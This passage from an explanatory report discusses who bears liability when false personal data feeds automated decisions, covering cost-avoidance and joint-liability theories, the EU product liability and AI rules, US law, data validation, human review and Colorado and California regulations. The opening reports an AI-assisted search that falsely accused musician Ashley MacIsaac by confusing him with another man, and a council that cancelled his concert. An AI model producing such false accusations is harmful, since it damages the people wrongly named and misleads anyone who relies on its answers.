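The council then apologised publicly. In a statement that Godin quotes, it admitted acting on "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search" and called the incident a case of mistaken identity. It thus told the people who had believed the accusation that it was false, which quietly removing an overview could not do. MacIsaac accepted the apology and said he would play there "when the timing is right".

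It is less clear whether the council owed him money. If they had a binding agreement, he might have had a claim for breach, but he had volunteered to perform and the reports mention no fee. He sued only Google, arguing that the cancellation resulted from a "foreseeable republication", meaning that Google should have expected readers to pass the accusation on. That description is fair, but it doesn't excuse the council for acting before it had checked the accusation.

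MacIsaac's fame helped him. Lawyers from around the world offered to take his case, and newspapers reported that he was innocent. He said he had sued partly for any "Joe Smith" without a public profile who might also be the subject of a false answer. An organiser who finds such an answer about an unknown musician can simply book somebody else.

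## Dividing liability among data supplier, provider and user

Ashley MacIsaac sued Google, whose model had confused him with another man, but not the council that cancelled his concert. If the case had continued, the court might have had to decide whether Google should pay for someone else's decision. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several rules for dividing such losses. These rules would divide liability differently even in the case of Mara Lind. Her landlord recorded false arrears, a company turned them into a score, and a letting agent used the score to refuse her a flat.

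### Who could have prevented the error most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

In this invented example, 1,000 people are looking for flats. Fifty have arrears, ten others are wrongly recorded as having them, and each false entry costs a family £2,000.

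| Precaution | Cost | False entries caught | Harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 0 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Landlords check all 1,000 ledgers, at £5 each | £5,000 | 9 | £2,000 | £7,000 |
| The scoring company first writes to the 60 people with arrears, at £3 each | £180 | 7 | £6,000 | £6,180 |
| The agent asks the same 60 for bank statements, at £20 each | £1,200 | 9 | £2,000 | £3,200 |

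The agent's check has the lowest total, so the agent should pay. But if everyone applies to five agents and each agent repeats the check, the total rises to £8,000 and the scoring company's letter becomes the best precaution. The case for correcting a record before users receive it therefore gets stronger as the number of users relying on it grows.

Courts rarely have such figures, and small changes in them can reverse the answer. The rule works best when only one party could have found the mistake, as with Equifax's faulty code.

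### Who profits from the score

If the company sells those 1,000 scores at £15 each, it takes in £15,000 while the false entries cost families £20,000. It can stay profitable because it doesn't pay for the harm. If it had to pay, it would need to catch more errors or charge more than £20 a score, and agents would find out whether the scores were worth that much.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, make a similar argument about the COMPAS risk score. The harm from its errors now falls on the people it wrongly classifies as dangerous, who are numerous, poor and badly placed to organise. Making providers, or sometimes decision-makers, liable would give them a reason to improve the predictions. If a system is proven to have a discriminatory effect, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai would also require the provider to prove that its data and the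 outcome it predicts are adequate.

COMPAS predicts new arrests, which are a poor measure of new crimes because American police arrest Black people disproportionately. This differs from an error in one person's data, because the provider chose what to predict and can change it. The provider could not have known that a prison official had ticked the wrong box for Glenn Rodríguez, but it could have helped him show how much that answer mattered.

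Profit is also a poor basis for dividing liability when none of the parties makes any. The foundation behind San Francisco's bail assessment provided it for free, and a non-profit's staff left Lamonte Mims's jail term out of his assessment. The family of the man he helped to rob and kill lost as much as they would have if a company had sold the score.

### The user who chose to act

Suppose the letting agent's clerk types Lind's salary as £2,800 instead of £28,000, and the agent refuses her. The agent should clearly pay, since it made both the mistake and the decision. The case against HMRC is almost as strong, because it had payroll records and time to check them. The case is much weaker against a lender that bought an Equifax score in April 2022 and could not have seen the fault.

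In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what the system did, and this protects the system and its makers. An employee who must process 80 applications a day and sees only the words "high risk" is in this position. That is a good reason not to punish the employee, but not a good reason to excuse the agency that set the workload and bought the score.

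Making users liable can also change what providers build. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents an economic model of doctors who are liable when an AI's errors fall mainly on a disadvantaged group of patients. As liability rises, doctors first use the AI less for those patients, then more once the firm has invested in reducing the disparity. Requiring equal accuracy for both groups can harm both, because it distorts the firm's investment. These results are theoretical and concern unequal accuracy rather than false records, but they suggest that mild liability may only make users avoid difficult cases.

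### Many hands and joint liability

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the "problem of many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people contribute to a computer system, each contribution may look too small to deserve blame, and nobody answers for the result. In Lind's case a bookkeeper chose the wrong line, an engineer set a threshold and an agent followed office policy.

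Lind may not be able to find out what the supplier, provider and user each did. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that proprietary algorithms are hard to examine, even when a court can order evidence to be produced. Joint liability deals with this by letting the victim claim the full amount from any responsible party, which must then recover the others' shares.

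Suppose a court holds the landlord 50% responsible for a £2,000 loss, the scoring company 30% and the agent 20%. If the landlord is bankrupt, the other two have to cover its £1,000 share. This is hard on the agent, which could have to pay the full £2,000 if the scoring company went bankrupt too, despite being only 20% responsible. But without this rule, Lind, who did nothing wrong, would lose the money.

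Joint liability should still apply only to those who failed to do something they ought to have done. If the landlord had invented the arrears and forged documents to support them, an agent who had asked for proof and examined it should owe nothing.

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, each controller responsible for damage from the same processing is liable for all of that damage, but a controller is exempt if it proves that it was not responsible in any way. The SCHUFA judgment will make this harder for the seller of a score to prove by pointing to its customer's decision.

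### Duties tied to the quality of data

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposes in *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development* (2019) that firms should have to compensate people they harm by using faulty data, and pay punitive damages if they did so repeatedly or wilfully. Regulators would set standards for collecting and checking data, and courts could use these to judge whether a firm had been careful enough.

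Pasquale takes his model from medicine. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a hospital itself owes patients certain duties, including reasonable care over its equipment, regardless of its contracts with doctors and manufacturers. He sees a similar duty for AI developers to choose their data sources carefully. He also wants them to record where their data came from and whom they passed it to, as good practice requires for American health records. With these records, the scoring company could trace the report of Lind's arrears to one landlord and warn every agent who had received it.

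Pasquale writes mainly about training data, which the developer selects. Providers can object that they don't control what users enter later. He anticipates a version of this objection, that nobody blames Microsoft for a ransom note written in Word, because the program is a blank slate. He answers that AI developers have had ample warning that their systems classify people and can malfunction.

The Therac-25 radiation machine shows how a provider can be at fault even when the trouble starts with a typing mistake. In Texas in 1986, an operator entered the wrong type of treatment and quickly corrected it. The software did not register the correction properly, and the patient received a fatal overdose. The manufacturer could not have stopped the operator from pressing the wrong key, but it could have built a machine that handled the correction safely. A provider of predictions can likewise reject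 impossible dates, show which answers changed a result and make corrections easy. It can't detect a plausible lie and should not be liable for one.

### The EU's new rules for defective products

In the EU, the maker of a defective product must compensate people the product injures, even if nobody proves the maker was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive, explicitly extends this rule to software. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither law.

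Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it online. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, class AI providers as manufacturers but exclude information from the definition of a product. The scoring company's program is therefore covered, while the landlord's ledger probably isn't.

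A data supplier might still be liable if its service is a component of the software. The directive's recitals give the example of a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A daily feed of rent records that a scoring program needs in order to work looks similar, but no court has yet considered the point. The directive gives Lind no claim against the letting agent, because it doesn't make mere users liable. An agent that built its own scoring program, however, could count as a manufacturer.

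The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of evidence, if necessary in an easily understood form. The court protects trade secrets when it does so. It can also presume part of what the claimant has to prove.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect |
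| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | A defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | A defect |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

The defendant can rebut each presumption. A claimant who relies on the last one doesn't have to explain how an AI system works, which most people couldn't do. The three-year deadline also allows for errors that surface late, because it runs from when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. However, the right to claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

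### Whether a false input makes software defective

Software is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to the recitals, includes mistakes caused by lack of concentration. A user's false entry doesn't by itself make a program defective, but failing to guard against one that is obvious and dangerous might.

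Suppose a hospital program calculates a baby's dose at 10 milligrams per kilogram. A nurse types 70 kilograms instead of 7, and the program recommends 700 milligrams instead of 70, although it has the baby's age. Parents could reasonably expect it to reject that weight. If the nurse types 7.9 instead of 7.0, the dose is 79 milligrams, and no program could detect the error from the baby's age. A court would probably find the program defective only in the first case.

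The nurse's mistake would not then reduce what the manufacturer owed the family, because the directive disregards a third party's contribution. A warning to check all entries would also not be enough to make an otherwise defective program safe. This is much stricter than the Georgia court's approach in the ChatGPT case, where warnings helped OpenAI win.

### Why a refused loan does not count

The directive compensates only certain kinds of damage, and most of the losses described so far fall outside it.

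| Loss caused by defective software | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A refused loan or flat, or a higher interest rate | No, a purely financial loss |
| Discrimination or a breach of privacy, without other damage | No |
| A medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Wages lost because of that illness | Yes |
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Private photographs that the software deletes | Yes |
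| A credit bureau's own file, corrupted by bad code | No, as the bureau uses it professionally |

Lind could not recover the cost of a more expensive flat. If the refusal made her ill, she could in principle claim for the illness and the wages she lost because of it, but she would have to show that a software defect had caused the illness. The exclusion limits the number of claims a manufacturer might face, but it also rules out compensation for the most predictable harm that a faulty credit or tenant score can do.

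People with such losses have to claim under other laws, which the directive leaves intact. The GDPR is the most promising, because it covers financial loss and distress and can also make the landlord and the agent liable.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed a second law in September 2022, for claims based on fault. The proposal would have eased the claimant's burden of proof, let courts order AI providers to produce evidence, and presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

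The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop its proposed AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The American vice-president, JD Vance, had just criticised EU regulation at a summit in Paris, but the proposal was already in trouble, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). One parliamentary committee had called it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). Some lawmakers and governments tried to save it (Kroet, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, 2025). The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

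The proposal would have helped people in Lind's position less than it may seem, because its recitals excluded harm from a decision that a person made after considering an AI system's advice. It would not have covered a letting agent who read Lind's score and then refused her.

### Obstacles in American law

A person who sues for negligence in the United States must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused their injury. Duty is often the first element that is hard to prove, because the victim usually has no relationship with the company. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), an impostor had obtained credit cards in a man's name. South Carolina's Supreme Court accepted that the harm was foreseeable but held that the banks owed the man no duty because he was not their customer. Edward French had even less connection to the staff who scored Mims, because none of the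 data were about him.

American courts also generally refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, partly because one mistake could create liability to an unlimited number of people. They make an exception for false information given carelessly, but this mainly protects people who relied on the information. A letting agent who accepted a bad tenant because of a false score might therefore have a claim, but Lind would not, because she never relied on her score.

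Victims also cannot easily use product liability law. In *Rodgers v. Christie*, a federal appeals court declined to treat a bail assessment as a product.

The FCRA fills part of this gap for credit, job and tenant reports, but it blocks many ordinary negligence and defamation claims over them unless the defendant acted with malice or intent to injure. It lets consumers sue a data supplier only for mishandling a dispute that a credit bureau has passed on. A tenant therefore can't sue a landlord under the act just for carelessly reporting false arrears.

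Proving causation is hardest where many people compete for the same thing. Let a be the share of similar applicants whom an agent accepts with a correct file, and b the share it accepts with the false entry. If the entry never helps anyone, the chance that it caused a particular refusal is

probability of causation = (a − b) / (1 − b)

If the agent accepts 60% of applicants with a correct file and 10% with the false one, the probability that the false file caused a rejection is 56%. Courts normally require more than 50%, so the applicant could recover the whole loss. If the agent accepts only 40% with a correct file, the probability is 33% and the applicant gets nothing. With 20 equally good applicants for one flat, it can't exceed 5%. A careless scoring company is therefore least likely to be held liable for such losses where housing is most scarce. Some states compensate patients for a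 lost chance of recovery, but courts have rarely extended this beyond medicine.

Government bodies have further protection. The federal government accepts liability for many careless acts by its employees, but not for claims arising from misrepresentation, which can include an honest false statement. However, in *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz* (2024), where a federal lender had allegedly reported a repaid loan as overdue, the Supreme Court held unanimously that consumers can sue federal agencies under the FCRA. States have their own immunity. Officials may also escape liability, as they did in the *Cahoo* case over Michigan's false fraud findings, although the contractors there still faced trial.

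Providers can then use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. Pasquale cites "hold harmless" clauses in contracts for electronic health records, which protect the seller even if a fault it has repeatedly been told about kills someone. Such a clause can't normally remove the claim of a patient who never signed it, but it can make the hospital pay for harm caused by a program that only the seller can repair. The EU directive forbids manufacturers to limit their liability to the injured person by contract, but it generally lets them negotiate with business customers over who bears the final cost. A large provider may therefore still be able to pass the cost to a small letting agency.

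## Safeguards against acting on false personal data

Most of these liability rules would do little for Mara Lind, because she lost only money and could not easily prove what caused the loss. She would have been better off if somebody had caught the false arrears before the letting agent refused her. The best time to catch an error is before scoring, when nobody has relied on it yet.

### Recording where each fact came from

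The simplest safeguard is to store a source and a date with every fact. The record of Lind's arrears would then include the landlord's name, the month of the supposed missed payment and a note that nobody had checked it with her. The record should also show whether each fact was observed or estimated. A data broker in Cook County worked out house prices from the tax paid, and this label would have distinguished them from prices copied from a deed.

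Counting records by date can reveal errors that don't show in the total. If HMRC had counted its flagged journeys by year, it would have seen at once that its search covered five years instead of one.

Keeping such records takes work, and companies resist disclosing them. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, will let people who receive an adverse decision ask for the "types, categories, and sources" of the personal data used. Draft rules of 6 October 2026 would require the system's user to name each source, such as a particular data broker, court or employer. The rules would also presume that users know where their suppliers got the data.

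Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects to this on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. He argues that some companies can't trace every source, and that the law would not mention categories if it required companies to name every source. But if categories were enough, the law would not need to mention sources as well, and someone who learns only that an error came from "public records" doesn't know which office to write to. Crenshaw's objection to the presumption is stronger, since an employer can't name a broker's supplier if the broker won't reveal it.

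Recording where personal data came from doesn't guarantee that it is true. For example, the false death entries of April 2025 came from the Social Security Administration, which is normally the best source for death records.

### Stricter matching and tests on inputs

Matching software can classify two records as "same person", "different person" or "possible match", and leave the possible matches for staff to examine. Fellegi and Sunter (1969) included this third group in *A Theory for Record Linkage*. The match that cost Helen Marsh a benefit because of Helena Marsh's car would belong in it, because the vehicle register had no birth date to compare.

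Suppose an agency finds 2,000 such doubtful matches, of which 200 are wrong. Checking them all at £5 each costs £10,000. If a wrong refusal costs a family £3,750, as in the earlier example, the 200 mistakes would cost families £750,000. The check is worth it, provided staff look at new evidence, such as the birth date on the claimant's passport.

Other tests check the values themselves. A range test rejects a value outside set limits, and a change test flags a value that differs sharply from the previous one. Suppose Lind earns £28,000, the limits are £5,000 and £500,000, and the change test flags any change of more than half.

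| Salary entered | Range test | Change test |
|---|---|---|
| £280 | Flagged | Flagged |
| £280,000 | Passes | Flagged |
| £26,000 | Passes | Passes |

Large companies run such tests automatically. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system at Google that compares each new batch of data with a written description of the expected data and alerts engineers to differences. Hundreds of teams were using it to check several petabytes a day.

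A system that flags unusual values is good at finding a broken feed or a column in the wrong units, but much worse at finding a single plausible error, like most of the wrong house prices in Cook County. Tighter limits catch more errors but also flag people whose circumstances have changed, such as a graduate starting a first job. The system's users should therefore query a flagged value rather than treat the flag as grounds for refusal.

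### Comparing scores before and after a software change

Equifax's error in 2022 arose after the data had passed any such test. To catch that kind of fault, a provider runs the same files through the old and new programs and compares the results. If the change affects a share q of files, a random sample of n files includes at least one affected file with the probability

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

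With 300 files, a provider has a 95% chance of including at least one affected by an error that occurs in one file in 100. If the error occurs in one file in 1,000, the provider needs about 3,000 files for the same chance. Computers can score that many in moments, so most of the time is spent by engineers deciding which differences they intended.

The provider has to compare each person's two scores, not just the averages. If 5% of people gain 25 points and another 5% lose 25, the average stays the same, and a chart of all the scores may hardly change.

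A single test on release day can also miss an error that grows over time. If Equifax's program had kept using the date of the test as the current date, every score would have been right that day. Engineers can guard against this by setting the test computer's clock forward a few months, and by scoring files whose correct scores are known every day after the release.

Colorado's law will let people ask for the software's version number, if it has one. A borrower like Dana Ruiz, whose file had no error to dispute, could then find out whether her score came from a faulty release.

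### A second source and time to answer

After a score is produced, the user can still check the facts behind it against a source that collected them separately. HMRC's payroll check did this by comparing airline records with employers' wage reports, which are unlikely to share a mistake. The check reduces privacy somewhat, because the user has to collect more data about everyone the score flags. It also doesn't help people missing from the second source, such as the self-employed in HMRC's case, so users should treat a missing record as no evidence either way.

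The person concerned is often the best second source. HMRC now writes to families first and stops the payments only if a month passes without a reply. A family that really has emigrated therefore gets an extra month of benefit, about £117 for one child. For the 9,010 ineligible claimants in the 2025 rollout, the total would have been about £1.1 million, or somewhat more with larger families. HMRC could have given everyone a month's notice for about 2% of the £60 million it expected to save, and most of the eligible families would probably have kept receiving their payments without interruption.

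Notifying people doesn't help if the notice never arrives or doesn't reveal the false fact. Michigan sent fraud questionnaires to addresses that people had left years earlier, then treated those who didn't reply as guilty. A letter to Lind that said only "we use automated scoring" would not have prompted her to look for her bank statement. Some decisions also can't be delayed for a month. A judge has to decide quickly whether to release someone who has just been arrested, and a fraudster who gets a warning may move the money.

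### Whether human reviewers notice wrong inputs

Many laws rely on a person to catch the software's errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require.

Laboratory experiments support him. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were correct throughout. Some students also had a computer aid that was occasionally wrong. When the aid gave no alert for an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges, students followed it in 65% of cases.

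Showing people how a model works may not help them catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model priced a few unusual flats badly, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Participants who could see the model's inner workings were worse at spotting these mistakes than those who couldn't, apparently because they had too much to look at. Pointing out the unusual values seemed to help, which is a good reason to show reviewers the results of range and change tests.

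The most encouraging evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the inputs, so the workers saw wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared those scores with the correct ones and found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

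This doesn't prove that the hotline workers noticed the wrong inputs. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they may have formed their own view, which is probably what makes a review useful. The San Francisco prosecutor who accepted the assessment of Lamonte Mims also had other information, the criminal record. The difference may be that the hotline workers had to use their other information in every case.

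Organisations can ask reviewers to reach a view before they see the score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar designs on 199 people and found that participants relied less on wrong advice. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an employer may be tempted to drop them.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 2025), 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made decisions with an AI's help. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. The inputs were not false, but the result is another reason not to assume that experienced staff will resist a bad recommendation.

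A review is worth its cost only if it finds enough errors. Suppose one file in 100 contains a serious error, each error costs someone £2,000, and a five-minute review costs £2. The review is worth its cost if the reviewer catches more than 10% of the errors. Few organisations know what share their reviewers catch, but they could measure it by planting false entries in test files, as airports test screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into their X-ray displays.

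The bill first considered by the Colorado General Assembly defined "meaningful human review" as review by a trained person who has authority to override the decision, considers "relevant, available primary evidence" and does not default to the system's output. A reviewer who sees only the score and a summary would not meet that definition. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the state's first draft rules would also have required an independent reviewer where feasible and a staffed, documented process. Crenshaw considers the later draft too prescriptive as well, and says the law requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision.

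### Access, correction and a fresh decision

If an error gets past all of these checks, the person harmed needs to see the data, have it corrected and get a new decision. European data protection law gives people the right to see and correct their data, and to contest some automated decisions. American credit law has a dispute process, which helps if the error is in the credit file and the bureau does more than ask the original source whether the data is right.

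When people have to exercise a right themselves, many of those it is meant to help do not. In Telangana, only about a quarter of the families who could apply to have their cancelled ration cards rechecked did so, and some of the rest were probably entitled to a card. An organisation that finds a fault affecting many people should therefore correct all the cases itself, as Michigan did when it reviewed its fraud findings.

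Correcting the file also doesn't undo the decision. If the scoring company removes the arrears from Lind's file but nobody calculates a new score, the agent still has a note that she is "high risk". Even if the agent reconsiders, the flat may already have gone to someone else. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, Colorado's draft rules of August 2026 would have required the user to put the adverse outcome on hold, where possible, until it had corrected the data. That could protect a tenant facing eviction or a family about to lose a benefit, but a landlord with 20 applicants would find it harder to keep a flat empty for one of them.

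### Passing the correction on

A false fact usually exists in several copies, and correcting one of them leaves the others as they were.

| Where Lind's error is corrected | What is still wrong |
|---|---|
| The letting agent's file | The ledger, the score and every other agent's copy |
| The scoring company's file | The ledger, which may restore the error with the next monthly upload |
| The landlord's ledger | Every copy that the landlord has already sent out |

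A correction should start at the record where the error began and then pass to everyone who received the incorrect data, so each organisation has to keep a list of its recipients. The GDPR requires a controller to tell each recipient about a correction unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the consumer has to ask, and can have a credit bureau notify anyone who received the report in the past six months, or two years if the report was for employment. Automatic notice protects people who don't know who has their data, but notice on request lets someone avoid reminding an employer of an accusation the employer may have forgotten.

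Under Colorado's October draft, a user that doesn't hold the relevant data would have 15 days to give the person a list of everyone who does, with instructions for contacting them. Crenshaw wants to allow 45 days and have users name only the company that supplied them directly. Under that proposal, Lind might wait 45 days for the agent to name the scoring company, and up to another 45 for the scoring company to name the landlord. The draft's list would help her find the source of the error, but not necessarily other agents who had already received the incorrect data.

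### Why predictions are harder to correct than facts

The legal scholar Hideyuki Matsumi has argued that correction rights suit facts about the past and present but not forecasts. *Predictions and Privacy* (Matsumi, 2018) distinguishes guesses about things that are already true or false, such as whether someone is married, from guesses about the future, such as whether they will divorce within two years. People can usually show that a guess of the first kind is wrong, but they can't do this for a forecast before the time comes.

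Matsumi and Solove (2025), in *The Prediction Society*, add that acting on a forecast can make it impossible to test. If the agent turns Lind away as a likely bad payer, nobody can find out whether she would have paid the rent on that flat. They conclude that predictions, which exist "in the twilight between truth and falsehood", require more than rights to correction and duties of accuracy.

The distinction is useful, but it leaves more room for correction than it may seem, because many of the harmful predictions in the cases above were about the past or present.

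| Prediction | Can the person disprove it now? |
|---|---|
| This voter is a foreigner | Yes, with a passport |
| This family has left Britain | Yes, with evidence of living there |
| This claimant earned A$1,000 in that fortnight | Yes, if the payslips still exist |
| This tenant will miss a payment | No |

A forecast can rest on information that the person can disprove. Lind can prove that she paid her rent in March. The company then has to recalculate, and her estimated risk falls from 31% to 6%. She has shown that 31% was the wrong result for her facts, without having to prove that she will pay next year's rent.

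Forecasts can also be tested statistically. If 1,000 tenants each have an estimated risk of 31%, about 310 of them should miss a payment. If only 150 do, the model overestimates the risk. The legal site Jotwell's review of Matsumi and Solove's article similarly points out that mathematical and empirical testing may refute supposedly scientific predictions. But such a test requires data on tenants whom landlords accepted despite their scores, and it cannot show whether Lind's own file is correct.

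Matsumi's argument is strongest when all of a person's data are true, as with someone who pays on time but lives in a postal code full of people who pay late. For such cases, Matsumi suggests "procedural accuracy", which means checking how an organisation made a prediction instead of whether the prediction is true. The Jotwell review goes further and calls for laws beyond privacy and data protection that regulate digital services and AI directly.

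### The EU AI Act's postponed rules

The most relevant parts of the EU's AI Act do not apply yet. Article 26(4) requires the user of a high-risk system to ensure that input data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, as far as the user controls those data. High-risk systems include many used for credit, jobs and public benefits.

Article 26(4) doesn't mention truth, so false arrears could pass this test because they are highly relevant to whether a tenant will pay. The act sets a stricter standard for training data, which should be free of errors as far as possible. A user that buys a finished score also has little control over the data behind it. Article 26(4) would therefore apply to an agency that runs a model on its own records, but probably not to Lind's letting agent. The GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate remains the better protection against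 a false entry.

Other articles of the AI Act are more useful. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose and as resilient as possible to errors. This could support a duty to reject impossible inputs. Users of these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 lets a person who suffers a significant adverse decision ask the user to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

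These duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products as safety components. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, the delay was meant to have technical standards and support ready before enforcement starts.

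It is less clear whether the right to an explanation, in Article 86, already applies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it may have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the ones postponed. No court is known to have ruled on this.

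### Colorado's right to correct personal data

Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The 2024 act would have been the strongest law of this kind in the United States. It would have given people a chance to correct false personal data behind an adverse decision and to appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

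Colorado's legislature kept the right to correct data but removed several duties that might have prevented errors. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, lists the removed duties as the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, risk management programmes and impact assessments. The law's scope also changed from systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision to technology that "materially influences" one, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains.

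From 1 January 2027, a user of the technology will have 30 days after an adverse decision to explain in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it. The person affected can then ask how to obtain and correct "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate" data, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". That phrase is weaker than the old one because it might no longer require a review that is technically easy but expensive.

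The law does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". This exemption resembles Matsumi's distinction but is cruder, because it treats all predictions alike. A company that estimated someone's past income by averaging, as Australia did, might call the result a prediction and refuse to change it, even though a payslip would disprove it. The section on correction also doesn't expressly require a new score once the data are corrected, though a sensible regulator would read the right to reconsideration as including one.

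The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would have required users of this technology to disclose any score that was a main reason for a decision, and the data behind it. In one of its examples, a tenant has to pay a larger deposit because she scored 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, based on her rental history and credit score. She would learn from the disclosure which records to check for errors.

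The October draft still lets people ask to see their scores. Crenshaw objects that people could use them to work out a company's model. One person's score reveals very little about a formula, although thousands might reveal more. He has a better objection to the draft's presumption that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome agreed with it. The presumption would also apply when a careful reviewer independently reached the same conclusion, though the user could rebut it with evidence of a real review.

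The comment period was due to close on 26 October 2026 unless the hearing ran longer, and the state must adopt final rules by 1 January, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. No final version is known yet. A court challenge by the AI company xAI could have delayed the law, but in late November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the law's starting date.

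Enforcement may be weak. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and until 2030 must usually give an offender 60 days to fix a violation first, if a fix is possible, though not when the violation is knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work would need 0.4 of an extra employee. The law creates no new right to sue, so a tenant whose landlord ignores a correction would have to rely on the attorney general to act on her complaint, or find a claim under another law.

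### California's rules on automated decisions

From 1 January 2027, businesses in California that use automated technology for significant decisions must also comply with new rules, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Zweifel-Keegan compares these rules with Colorado's.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
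| Who must comply | Users of any size, including non-profits | Businesses above certain limits, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue |
| Role of the technology | Materially influences the decision | Replaces human involvement |
| Notice beforehand | A general public notice is enough | Must explain the data used and the person's rights |
| Correction of false data | Part of the law on automated decisions | Only under the state's general privacy law |
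| Human involvement | Review, if commercially reasonable | An opt-out beforehand or an appeal afterwards, with exceptions |

California counts a person as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, review it with any other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. A letting agent who rejects everyone marked "high risk" without looking further would fail that test, so the rules would apply if the agency were large enough. An agent who reviewed each file properly would be outside the rules, even if they missed a false entry. This gives businesses a reason to review decisions properly, but it leaves applicants with fewer rights when a review misses an error.

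People can ask a California business how the system used their data, what output it produced and how that affected the decision. To correct a false fact, they have to make a separate request under the general privacy law. When hiring, an employer does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the system only to assess how well someone could do the job and the system does this without unlawful discrimination. An applicant whose profile contained a stranger's job history might therefore be able to see the error and have it corrected, but have no right under these rules to have a person reconsider the rejection.
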